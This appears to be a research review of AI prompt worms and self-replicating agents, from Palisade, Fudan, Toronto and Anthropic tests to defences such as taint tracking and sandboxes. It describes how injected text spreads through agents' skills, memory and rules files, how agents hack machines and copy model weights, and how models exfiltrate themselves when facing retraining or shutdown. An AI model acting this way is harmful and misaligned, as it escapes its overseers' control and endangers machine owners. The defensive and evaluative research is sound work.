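Zha and Wang report that the attack worked 100% of the time with both models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. That figure deserves little weight because they do not say how many trials it rests on, and both are small models that were well out of date by May 2026. Their study is good evidence that a worm can cross from one framework to another, but not of how often this would happen.

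### Why a paraphrase can break the chain

Agents seldom forward a message word for word. They summarise it, shorten it or fit it into a report, which can preserve the topic but drop the request to pass it on. In the AgentWorm tests, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague after a few retellings, and the instructions became vaguer. This is why the direct-message chains were the shortest. Each hop by direct message succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 96% for skills, which every agent downloads as identical copies from the same place.

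*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tracked this drift over up to ten hops. Two agents exchanged messages, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. The researchers seeded the chain with ideologies, some harmless and some not, and had another model improve the wording over many generations. A text promoting American dominance turned into advice about the Linux computers that the agents ran on. Another, about AI's superiority to people, became a text about deferring to human authority. Both kept spreading, so a worm can continue to spread after paraphrasing has defeated its purpose.

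Texts survived better when they included an instruction to copy them exactly, but a filter can recognise an exact copy much more easily than a new paraphrase. Zha and Wang instead used language models to search for wording that keeps its effect when an agent summarises it. They say that this worked better than ordinary wording but publish no figures.

Persistent memory helps a worm because the stored text comes back unchanged after the conversation that delivered it ends. Where the text is stored also matters. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents passed the infection on in 55% of encounters when they had saved it in the file that loads automatically, and in 17% when they had saved it elsewhere. Most failures in the second group happened because the infected agent never brought the subject up, either because it overlooked the text on its disk or because it saw no reason to follow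 it.

The choice of model made a large difference too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers had placed the text in the agent's own instructions, the model refused it, deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4, a capable model, was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 when the text asked for a specific action, such as running an installation script from an unknown source. GPT-5.4 had been immune to a text about AI supremacy in a different test, so a model that rejects an alarming idea may still accept a routine technical request.

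That other test put one infected agent in a team of six assigned to write software. After a text about whale welfare spread through a team of Haiku 4.5 agents, they dropped their work and started writing code to translate whale calls. The AI supremacy text spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents, which wrote manifestos and tried to make the text survive restarts. They probed the cloud system they ran on in only one of 20 trials.

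### Stopping stored text from coming back

Zha and Wang designed a defence around the order of events. A file becomes dangerous when somebody untrusted influences what an agent writes to it at time *t₁*, the model reads it at *t₂* and the agent then does something risky at *t₃*, with *t₁* < *t₂* < *t₃*. Risky actions include running commands, messaging other agents and changing settings. Removing any one of these events breaks the chain. The software around the model keeps track of which files contain untrusted text and intervenes at a different point for each kind:

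- The agent cannot change its core instructions at all while it is running. Only an administrator can.
- The agent can write untrusted text to ordinary files, but the model may not read those files again while it has the power to take risky actions. A separate program can still check a file and report a short result, such as an error code.
- New long-term memories go to a waiting area. The software admits only entries that fit a fixed format, which has no room for commands or general instructions.
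- The agent may read emails, web pages and messages from other agents, but afterwards it loses its risky powers, or needs approval to use them, until its context is reset or an outside check clears it.

The design's main strength is that it doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. Zha and Wang report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and they prove that no worm of this kind can complete its chain. The proof assumes that the software detects every relevant read and action and never loses track of untrusted text. It also assumes that the software blocks risky actions after the agent has read something untrusted, but the design lets a person approve them, so a user who approves requests without reading them could let the worm through.

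The defence's drawbacks are harder to judge. The researchers apparently tested it on only one of the three frameworks. They say normal work continued, but they have not published how much the checks slow an agent down. An assistant that reads and answers email all day would keep losing its permission to send messages, so its owner would face constant requests for approval or pressure to loosen the rules. The researchers also acknowledge that an agent with strictly formatted memory can remember less.

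Simply removing agents' permissions is a poor defense. When Zha and Wang disabled messaging, the worm stayed in the infected agent but could not spread. When they disabled file writing instead, it could still spread but could not persist in new agents. Disabling both stopped the worm but also removed most of what makes an agent useful.

### Warnings and sandboxes

A written warning is the easiest defence to add, but two studies found different results on how well it works. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas to each agent's instructions and saw almost no infections, even after they tried to develop texts that could overcome the warning. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text. Zhang and colleagues tried three warnings based on advice that circulates among OpenClaw users. A general warning to be cautious cut the worm's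 success rate from 65% to 55% across four models. Adding a rule that outside content is never an instruction lowered it to 53%, and a further rule against changing configuration files at a stranger's request lowered it to 37%.

The two studies used different models, which may explain some of the gap, but the attacks also differed. The first warning described the exact attack, a text that tries to spread itself, and that text could rely only on persuasion. AgentWorm looked like routine maintenance and could arrive inside a skill that the agent had chosen to install. Once it was in the rules file, it had the same authority as the warning beside it, and the model tended to follow whichever gave clearer steps. A warning is still worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but it should not be the only defense.

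OpenClaw already includes two stronger controls. One limits which commands an agent can run. In the tests it blocked all three harmful tasks, but agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. With the harmful tasks blocked, the agents' owners would have had little reason to suspect an infection. The other is a sandbox, which keeps whatever the agent writes in a temporary environment and discards it when the session ends. With the sandbox on, no stage of the attack succeeded. The sandbox presumably also discards useful changes to the agent's own files, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure this.

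Hardly anyone seems to use these controls. The researchers searched GitHub for public OpenClaw configuration files and found 14 from active deployments and 36 backups of real setups. None had the sandbox or the command limits switched on. Fifty files are a small sample of more than 40,000 installations, and people who publish their configuration may be less careful than others. Convenience is clearly one reason people avoid the controls. One user complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day and chose a weaker setting.

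### How close the tests come to real use

AgentWorm ran on real OpenClaw software with its default settings, but in a quiet, simulated chat. The researchers infected the first agent themselves and prepared the malicious pages and skills in advance. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to be slower and less reliable, because real channels are full of other messages and a person might notice one agent asking another to rewrite its rules. Zha and Wang connected their agents to real messaging services such as Slack and Telegram, though they controlled every account.

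Papadopoulos and colleagues came closest to testing how a worm spreads in a busy public setting. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network that had tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak, and tried to spread the worm through posts. The method that had produced successful worms in private conversations failed. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. When an agent was infected, its own posts about the infection were too watered down to infect other agents. The worm spread moderately only when the researchers added an ordinary malicious script that rewrote the agent's instructions. They also searched activity on the real Moltbook and found several attempts to start a prompt worm, but no sign that any had spread very successfully.

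These results justify their description of the threat as real but currently limited. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, likewise insists on distinguishing a controlled demonstration of a worm on unmodified software from evidence of uncontrolled spread on the internet. The experiments published so far provide only controlled demonstrations. Attackers also have simpler options than a worm. On a social network, they can flood the site with posts instead of persuading agents to repeat one. In a team of agents that share a computer, taking over any one agent gives them access to the machine.

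A prompt worm would be more useful to an outside attacker in a company where one agent answers outside email, another handles documents and a third can move money or change production systems. The attacker can write only to the first agent, and messages passed between the agents might be the only way to reach the third.

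## Agents that hack a computer and start a copy of themselves

A prompt worm can spread only to machines that already run an AI assistant, whereas a self-replicating agent brings a model with it and needs a way into a computer with suitable processors. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a security research laboratory, published what it believes is the first experiment in which an AI model hacked a computer and set up a working copy of itself there. The study, by Air and colleagues, covered ten models and more than 1,000 runs.

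### What the agents had to do

In the standard test, the researchers put two *containers* on one server and connected them with a private network. A container is a walled-off environment that looks to an agent like a separate machine. One container held the agent and a copy of a model's weights, and the other ran a vulnerable website.

The prompt named the website and told the agent to break in, gain root access, and get a model and its harness running on the captured machine. It also said the agent had full permission and should not stop to ask questions. The researchers wrote 22 versions of the prompt, none of which revealed the flaw. Some described the job as a hacking contest, others as an authorised security test or as safety research.

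Air and colleagues built four small websites as targets, each with one planted flaw of a common type:

- an administration panel with a login that an attacker could bypass
- a support-ticket form that ran some of what visitors typed as code
- a search page that passed visitors' text to its database as a command
- a dashboard that let visitors claim an administrator's role

Anyone who exploited the flaw could read the login details for the whole machine. The researchers tested all ten models on the administration panel and used the other three sites in later tests.

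The agents worked through a Linux command line with ordinary tools, including a network scanner and Python, and could run commands without human approval. Claude and GPT agents did the whole job in one session. The Qwen agents risked running out of context, so each one started a second agent after the break-in to do the copying. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests, even if it did not attack anything.

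### From 6% to 81% in a year

These are the results against the administration panel. The last two columns leave out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Agent's model | Model to install | Runs | Refusals | Gained root | Working replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 6 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 97% | 81% |
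| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 42 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 94% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 58% | 33% |

The success rate rose from 6% (2 of 36 runs) with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% (29 of 36) with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The samples are small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

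Nearly all of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained root access every time but got the weights onto the target in only 8 runs. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs but then usually failed to get the installed model to respond. Opus 4.6 rarely failed at either step. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Palisade links the rise to better hacking and better coding. On a target this easy, though, the Claude models' hacking had no room to improve. They got better at moving large files and configuring unfamiliar software, which is ordinary work for a system administrator and something AI companies train their models to do. The Qwen models still had trouble breaking in.

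Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability, because someone who wants the job done can reword the request, but it raises the success rates. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 drops to 72%, GPT-5.4 to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to 7%. The refusals were also too erratic to be much of a barrier to an attacker. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time on its first target, never on its second and 78% of the time on its third, apparently because of the third website's name.

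### Qwen copied itself, but Claude and GPT did not

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues gave them Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead. Only the Qwen agents copied their own weights, and the best succeeded in 33% of runs.

A successful Opus 4.6 agent leaves behind a Qwen model, which managed the same task in 19% of runs, so the second generation would be much worse at replicating than the first. Anthropic could also cut off the Opus agent's access to its servers, although the Qwen copies would keep running. The researchers included Claude and GPT to estimate what open-weight models might do once they catch up. The 81% success rate is useful for that estimate, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude could spread.

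The same qualification applies to a later Anthropic experiment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the agent ran on a very large model but installed a far smaller one on the test devices.

The Qwen results are lower but more worrying. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy of itself, while its successor, with the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), did so in 13% of runs. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4. Air and colleagues say it runs on consumer-grade hardware, but they tested it on a data-centre chip, so its performance on a home computer is an extrapolation.

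### Four machines on three continents

A replica that can only answer questions cannot copy itself again. To test whether replicas could carry out attacks themselves, Air and colleagues saved each successful one and used it as the starting point for an attack on another website. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B replicated in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

The copies were no worse at hacking than the original, gaining root access in 94% and 96% of runs at the later steps, compared with 64% at the first. They did worse at transferring and starting the model. Each step began with a working replica, so these percentages leave out failures at earlier steps. Multiplying the rates of full replication at each step gives about one complete three-step chain per thousand attempts. In a stricter version, where each agent had to launch the next one without help from the researchers'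 software, two Qwen models produced 3 working replicas in 48 runs.

In one demonstration, Air and colleagues replaced the containers with four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, rented from three cloud companies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with a single prompt and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started a new agent. That agent did the same in Finland, and the Finnish replica did the same in India. The website on each target machine had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last replica was ready to continue when the researchers ended the experiment.

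The researchers had prepared the route. On each machine, the name in the prompt already pointed to the next target's address, and every target had a GPU large enough for the model. The agents therefore never had to search for a victim, a step that Palisade's online growth simulator also leaves out by assuming an unlimited supply of targets. The result is also a single successful chain, with no success rate. It is good evidence that distance and national borders are no obstacle to a replicating agent. According to The Decoder, Palisade thinks they would seriously hinder whoever had to shut it down.

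### Whether anyone would notice

O'Reilly, an outside expert who spoke to The Guardian, thinks such an agent would almost certainly get caught, because it would have to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim. He compared this to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain" (quoted by Landymore in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*).

Palisade's paper says that a replicating agent leaves visible signs, but that they are easy to mistake for normal work because machine-learning companies move models and start new servers all the time. It also says that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical company takes 10 days to detect an intruder.

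That comparison is too favorable to the agent, because the ten-day figure covers intruders in general, and many of them don't need to move such a large file or occupy expensive processors. O'Reilly's objection is strongest for an ordinary office network, but few machines there could run the model anyway. Palisade's answer is more convincing for a company with many GPUs, which is where a replicating agent would have to go. A smaller model would also be less noticeable.

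The experiment's weak targets are a more serious problem. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their websites had no firewall or intrusion detection, and that real websites rarely leave a machine's login details in the places theirs did. According to The Decoder, the researchers expect well-defended systems to stop most attempts immediately. They reply that hacking ability is improving separately, and that their main contribution is about what an agent can do once it is inside. The Hugging Face attack two months later gives their reply some support, because agents obtained working credentials on the live systems of a company with its own security team.

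*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a more demanding test of hacking, put six leading AI systems into realistic practice networks. It concluded in June that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish, though they found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a real program outside the set exercises. The agents that took control of Hugging Face's clusters in July had the advantage of numbers, as there were hundreds of them.

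### The Fudan University experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had shown earlier that models could copy themselves when they did not have to hack into a computer first. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) tested two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. eWeek reports success rates of 50% and 90%, respectively, over ten trials.

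The same group then tested 32 AI systems in ten trials each, and 11 of them succeeded at least once (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The researchers told each agent to replicate but did not explain how. Their standard for success was in one way stricter than Palisade's, because both the model and the agent software had to be running and responding on the new machine, without depending on the original. They therefore mainly chose open-weight models, since a copy that still relied on OpenAI's servers would stop working as soon as OpenAI switched those servers off.

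Larger models generally did better. Success rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

These results seemed to contradict OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models and judged the risk of self-replication minimal. Differences between the tests explain part of the discrepancy. In the companies' tests, getting a machine involved a commercial cloud service or a Bitcoin wallet, whereas Fudan's agents only had to log in to a service on the researchers' own network, which then gave them the target. The harness may have mattered too. Pan and colleagues describe theirs as generic, with no special design for dangerous abilities, but the project's website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, describes it as optimised to bring out as much of the models' ability as possible. The harness had the model plan three steps ahead, for instance.

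Critics questioned how much the first paper had proved. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the agents copied themselves onto other file systems and that the researchers had succeeded where OpenAI's tests had not. But it argues that it is more useful to ask what kinds of self-replication there are and which systems can manage each. Pan and colleagues deny that their agents merely copied files, since an agent also had to find and install missing software, start the model and get the replica to respond. This does take planning, but an agent that somebody has let into a machine doesn't have to get past the owner's defences, which would normally stop it.

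In 2026 the Fudan researchers added hacking to their tests. In one test, agents spread through servers running Langflow, software for building AI agents. Langflow is a real product, so these servers are more like what an agent might find on the internet than the deliberately vulnerable websites Palisade wrote.

Another test measured only break-ins. The researchers set up 300 servers, each running one vulnerable service and one or three others with no known flaws, so the agent had to work out which to attack. Success rates for the 19 models ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. The models and tasks differ too much from Palisade's to compare the results directly, but the range suggests that agents gain access much less reliably when a target also runs services with no known flaws.

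Palisade's paper says that earlier work had not shown chain replication, but the Fudan website lists a chain in which an agent copied itself and asked the replica to make further copies. Palisade added the requirement that its agents break into each machine along the way.

### The UK institute's tests of separate skills

*RepliBench*, a 2025 paper by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing the model on new machines and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

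The institute cautions that the rise in its replication scores to over 60% came from simplified tests and does not mean that a model could replicate under real conditions. One reason is that an agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four in only about 13% of attempts, assuming that success at one stage did not affect the next.

Separate tests can include steps that Palisade skipped, such as obtaining computing power without stealing it, and they make it easier to see which missing skill prevents a model from replicating itself.

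### Whether an agent would try without being told

All the results so far measure ability. Palisade's test and Fudan's main experiment ordered agents to replicate, and *RepliBench* scores how well agents carry out assigned tasks. A model could do perfectly on all three and still never copy itself unless asked. Refusals are the closest Palisade's data come to measuring inclination, and GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs.

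A test of whether an agent is inclined to copy itself has to leave out any instruction to do so. Pan and colleagues tried this by giving an agent an unrelated task during which it came across signs that people intended to shut it down. They report cases in which the agent then copied itself to another machine. In a separate scenario, they told an agent to avoid being shut down, and it found ways to do so. That result is weaker evidence of inclination because the researchers had supplied the goal.

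In a 2024 study cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model then had an opportunity to copy its weights out, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The low control figure suggests that the model hardly ever behaved this way without a specific reason. This is consistent with the UK institute's finding of no spontaneous attempts and with the study by Zhang and others, in which models tried to replicate under operational pressure.

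Outside the laboratory, the Hugging Face agents did not install a model on any of the servers they controlled. This is only slightly reassuring, because another copy of the model would not have helped them learn about the scorer. An agent that could finish its task faster with more computing power might install one.

Air and colleagues worry that AI companies are unintentionally training their models to be inclined to protect and copy themselves. An agent with a long task does better if it keeps running and controls more resources, so training on such tasks could favour this behaviour. The prediction is theoretical, and the July agents fit it only partly. They seized whatever machines they could use, but some gave up their own runs to help the group.

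An agent does not need its own inclination to replicate if a person gives it that goal. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, who worked on *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), says of the study's replicating agent, "It is launched by a human" (The Standard, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*). Palisade's agents also spread because someone told them to. A criminal could give a similar instruction, so the relevant tests for that threat are those that measure ability.

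## Worms that run a language model on the machines they infect

Palisade told its agents which machine to attack. In June 2026, Guan, Papernot and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, described a worm they had built that finds its own targets. Once somebody starts it on one computer, it breaks into other machines and starts copies of itself. In October, Anthropic published a study of whether a similar worm could run on cheap household devices. Both projects aimed for a worm that runs its language model on the machines it infects, where no AI company could stop it by closing an account.

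### A new attack for each machine

The WannaCry worm spread to hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017 and disrupted the UK's National Health Service. It exploited a vulnerability, and installing a patch that had been available for months was enough to block it. Like the Morris worm and Mirai, it could use only the methods its makers had built in.

The Toronto worm scans the network, picks a machine, works out how it might be vulnerable and writes an attack to fit. If the attack fails, it tries another, and if nothing works it moves to a different machine. Because it has no fixed list of methods, no single patch can stop it. Patching still helps, because the worm uses published flaws that owners have not repaired and does not look for zero-days. It also exploits ordinary mistakes such as default passwords and badly configured services. An owner who fixed all of these weaknesses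 would keep it out, but Guan and colleagues consider them pervasive in company networks.

The worm uses an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers have not named and did not retrain. The model fits on a single high-end GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Cloud providers and research centres own many of these GPUs, but office laptops and security cameras lack them. The worm therefore makes two kinds of copy. On a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model and its own program. On a weaker machine, it installs only the program, which sends prompts to the model on an infected GPU machine and carries out the instructions it receives. An infected camera can then attack other devices on its network, even though it cannot run the model.

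Guan and colleagues argue that this changes the economics of hacking. A team of experts can tailor an attack to one company, but their time is expensive, so they concentrate on valuable targets. An ordinary worm costs almost nothing to spread but reaches only machines with the flaw it exploits. An AI worm could tailor its attacks and still spread cheaply, because it runs on processors its victims pay for. They add on their website that every connected machine becomes a possible target, if only as a base for the next attack. The attacker must first build the worm, which took the researchers a good deal of engineering.

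### How a small model managed it

Models small enough to run on one GPU are usually bad at hacking. They lose track of the goal, repeat attacks that have already failed and write code with errors. Guan and colleagues suspect that these models fail mainly because they lack knowledge. For example, a small model may correctly identify the type of flaw in a website but not recall exactly how to exploit it.

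The researchers' harness makes up for this. It divides an attack into eight phases, from scanning the network to starting the copy, and checks that the agent has finished each phase before letting it begin the next. Within a phase, the model answers a series of narrow questions, such as what to try next and whether that has already failed. The harness looks up documents on published vulnerabilities when they seem relevant. Copies of the worm also divide up the targets and pass on any passwords they find.

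The agent kept making errors when it tried to install itself, so the researchers wrote tools that package the worm, install the software it needs and launch it. The model steps in only when the tools fail. With these tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Palisade's agents had lower success rates, but their task was harder because they had to do the installation themselves.

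These tools are part of why the experiment is difficult to repeat. Guan and colleagues have withheld the harness code and the name of the model, and they plan to give access only to vetted researchers. That is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders cannot yet check the results. The paper was still under peer review when it appeared.

### Fifteen runs on 33 machines

The practice network, called FakeCorp, consisted of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They ran various versions of Linux and Windows, and each had at least one planted vulnerability. In each of 15 runs, the worm started on a single attacking machine with no information about the network and ran for seven days without human help. Because the worm could change its own code, the researchers probed the machines directly as well as checking its logs.

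| Stage the worm reached | Machines, on average | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator's access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 machines whose vulnerability the worm had identified. Both figures count machines the worm broke into, so a summary such as "about three-quarters of the network" does too, whereas the worm copied itself to fewer than two-thirds of the network's machines.

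The worm reached an average of 5.1 generations, where the copies made by one generation form the next. Two of the 15 runs reached a seventh generation.

A single attempt on a machine usually failed. The worm identified the vulnerability in 82% of attempts but gained administrator access in only 44%. Two-thirds of the failures at that stage came from faulty attack code, such as a misplaced quotation mark, after the agent had chosen a suitable method. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, multiplied the rates for each stage to estimate that a complete attack succeeds about 37% of the time. The worm compensated through repeated attempts. If a machine resisted one copy, another would later attack it with a new plan.

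The agent succeeded in 72% of cases when it had to turn limited access to a machine into full control, and in 63% when it attacked a network service. Its success rate was between 34% and 49% for attacks on web applications, for gaining full control on Windows and for attacks that relied on stolen credentials. On web applications, it often wasted effort on pages that did not exist. On Windows, it had to use a command line, although most of what a model learns about administering Windows assumes a screen with menus. Attacks with stolen credentials depended partly on luck, because the agent usually had to find the credentials on another machine first.

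Guan and colleagues also prepared three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on the two Linux flaws, for which its reference library contained publicly available instructions. These successes are evidence that the worm can follow new instructions, but little evidence of whether it could work out such an attack from a bare description. Even so, the researchers say the worm can exploit a new flaw within hours of its publication, whereas many owners still had not installed the patch against WannaCry months after its release.

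### How much of the thinking ran on stolen processors

In the 15 main runs, every copy of the worm sent its queries to a shared pool instead of running the model on the machines it captured, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to test several copies of the network at once. Five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines. When the worm captured one, it started extra copies but did not have to get the model working there.

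Guan and colleagues tested that step separately with real GPUs attached. The worm installed the model, started it and launched a new copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts. They say the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines infected, because a copy that fails to start its own model can use GPU machines the worm captured earlier. They accept that the pool may have made the spread look faster, since a worm with only one processor could face a long queue.

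The fallback assumes that the worm already controls GPU machines elsewhere. If a company has no GPUs that the worm can capture, every copy there would depend on a connection to outside machines, which a firewall might block. FakeCorp had no active firewall. Together, the two tests make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but the main runs don't show how long one would last on stolen processors alone.

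The network was also easy to attack in other ways. Every machine was vulnerable, none ran antivirus or intrusion-detection software, and any machine could contact any other. Landymore reports that O'Reilly, the security expert who doubted that Palisade's agents would go unnoticed, compared the environments in that test to "soft jelly". FakeCorp is open to the same criticism, although its flaws were much more varied. In a real network, the vulnerable machines would be mixed in with well-protected ones, and the worm would have to find them without setting off an alarm. But the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and a criminal would probably add one.

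The worm took about five days to infect half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. WannaCry did far more damage in less time. Guan and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as processors and models improve, but for now defenders would have days to notice an AI worm before it spread through even a small company.

### Fifteen television boxes and one model

Many homes contain a cheap device with poor security, though most lack an 80-gigabyte GPU. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet" within a year or sooner, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). The company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, followed on October 12 with experiments by William Zhou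 and Daniel Freeman.

They divided replication into five steps: find a device, gain the ability to run code on it, transfer the model's weights and software, get the model running, and repeat the process from the new device. They tested the steps in separate experiments, mostly with open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters.

One experiment tested whether cheap devices could run such a model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes, which connect a television to the internet, for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google. But a language model consists of layers, and each layer needs only the output of the one before it. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each box held two layers. It ran them and passed the result to the next box.

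This worked, but the boxes produced only 0.39 *tokens* (words or parts of words) a second. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, which is not much for an agent that has to read the results of its commands and write code. In a real botnet, the 15 boxes would probably be in different homes, so they would also have to exchange data over household internet connections. If somebody unplugged one, the model would stop until another device took over its two layers.

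Even a very large botnet would provide limited computing power. Kimwolf, an existing botnet, has infected some two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, or roughly one for every 15 devices. Together, the copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. An attacker could rent that much, but the botnet would be free to run and far harder to shut down.

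### Unfamiliar devices and inherited notes

Household devices use many different processors and operating systems. Anthropic had Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model with 9 billion parameters, try to get a model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. This ability to adapt to different hardware is the clearest difference between an AI worm and Mirai, whose developers had to prepare a version of their program for each kind of chip.

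The same small model did better when each generation left notes on its attempts for the next. Digital Trends reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Centrum.cz gives a range of 61% to 84% for the improved rate, so 84% may be the best result rather than the typical one. These rates cover only getting a model running on a device, not breaking into one or completing the whole cycle.

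Nobody retrained the model between generations, so the improvement came from the notes. A worm could in principle get better at handling new devices by keeping notes, without changing its model's weights, and it could send notes to existing copies far more easily than a new model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also benefited from notes left by earlier agents, but those notes stayed in one shared store, while a worm would carry its notes with it as it spread.

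The small models could do many of the steps but struggled to complete all of them in order. They were also slow. Centrum.cz reports that setting up a model on a new device takes 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) gives Anthropic's overall estimate as one to two days per new host.

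### The model that completed the cycle

GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to analyse its attackers' log, was the only open-weight model in the study to complete all five steps. When Anthropic tested it on a network of eight emulated Android devices, it spread to all eight in four of five trials. The Korea Times reports that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" did this, so some closed models presumably did too.

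Two features of the test made this much easier than a real attack. Each device had an open port, meant for software developers, that let anyone control it without a password. Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 is also far too large to run on a television box. It ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model from Meta on each device, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). The article is partisan and hostile to Anthropic, but Tom's Hardware also reported that a very large model had installed a much smaller one.

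Shutting down the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the worm in this experiment from spreading. Anthropic warns that a replicator of this kind would have "no centralized point to shut off", which may be true of a future worm whose model runs entirely on captured devices.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic predicts that small models will reach "this capability level", meaning that of GLM-5.2 in the simplified test, by the end of 2026 if they keep improving as fast as they have so far, Digital Trends reports. The company adds that small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. A model could meet the first prediction and still fail against a device with a password, but news reports often made a stronger claim. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, for instance, said that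 small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026.

In November La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical and mentioned no small model that had completed the cycle. The forecast also depends on progress continuing at its past rate. So far, small models that are good at the separate steps have not been able to combine them reliably.

Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, which evaluates models for AI developers and governments, expects it to take somewhat longer. He told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have named the summer of 2027 as the time to be really worried, but that Anthropic's employees may know more than he does about the latest research. The difference of about half a year matters less than whether such a worm could spread among devices that have any protection.

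### "Somewhat of a misnomer"

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who co-wrote a standard study of the Mirai botnet, thinks self-replicating models will come. But he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated AI's ability to adapt to new devices "in a compelling way," because the devices were emulated and the exploit was trivial.

His criticism of the exploit is right about the difficulty of the test, but Centrum.cz points out that some cheap TV boxes ship with the same developer port open, and that Kimwolf spread through it. Standard Android keeps the port closed until the owner turns it on and approves a connection. Anthropic's test is therefore unrealistic for an average phone or company laptop, but fairly realistic for the worst TV boxes on sale.

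Bailey also calls the term "self-replicating" "somewhat of a misnomer." A traditional worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, whereas Anthropic split one model across many. He expects a real AI botnet to infect most devices with a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. The Toronto worm already does this on machines without a GPU. His point applies well to GLM-5.2, which installed a different model from the one directing the attack, but less well to the Toronto worm's GPU test, where each success installed the same model and a new copy of the same program.

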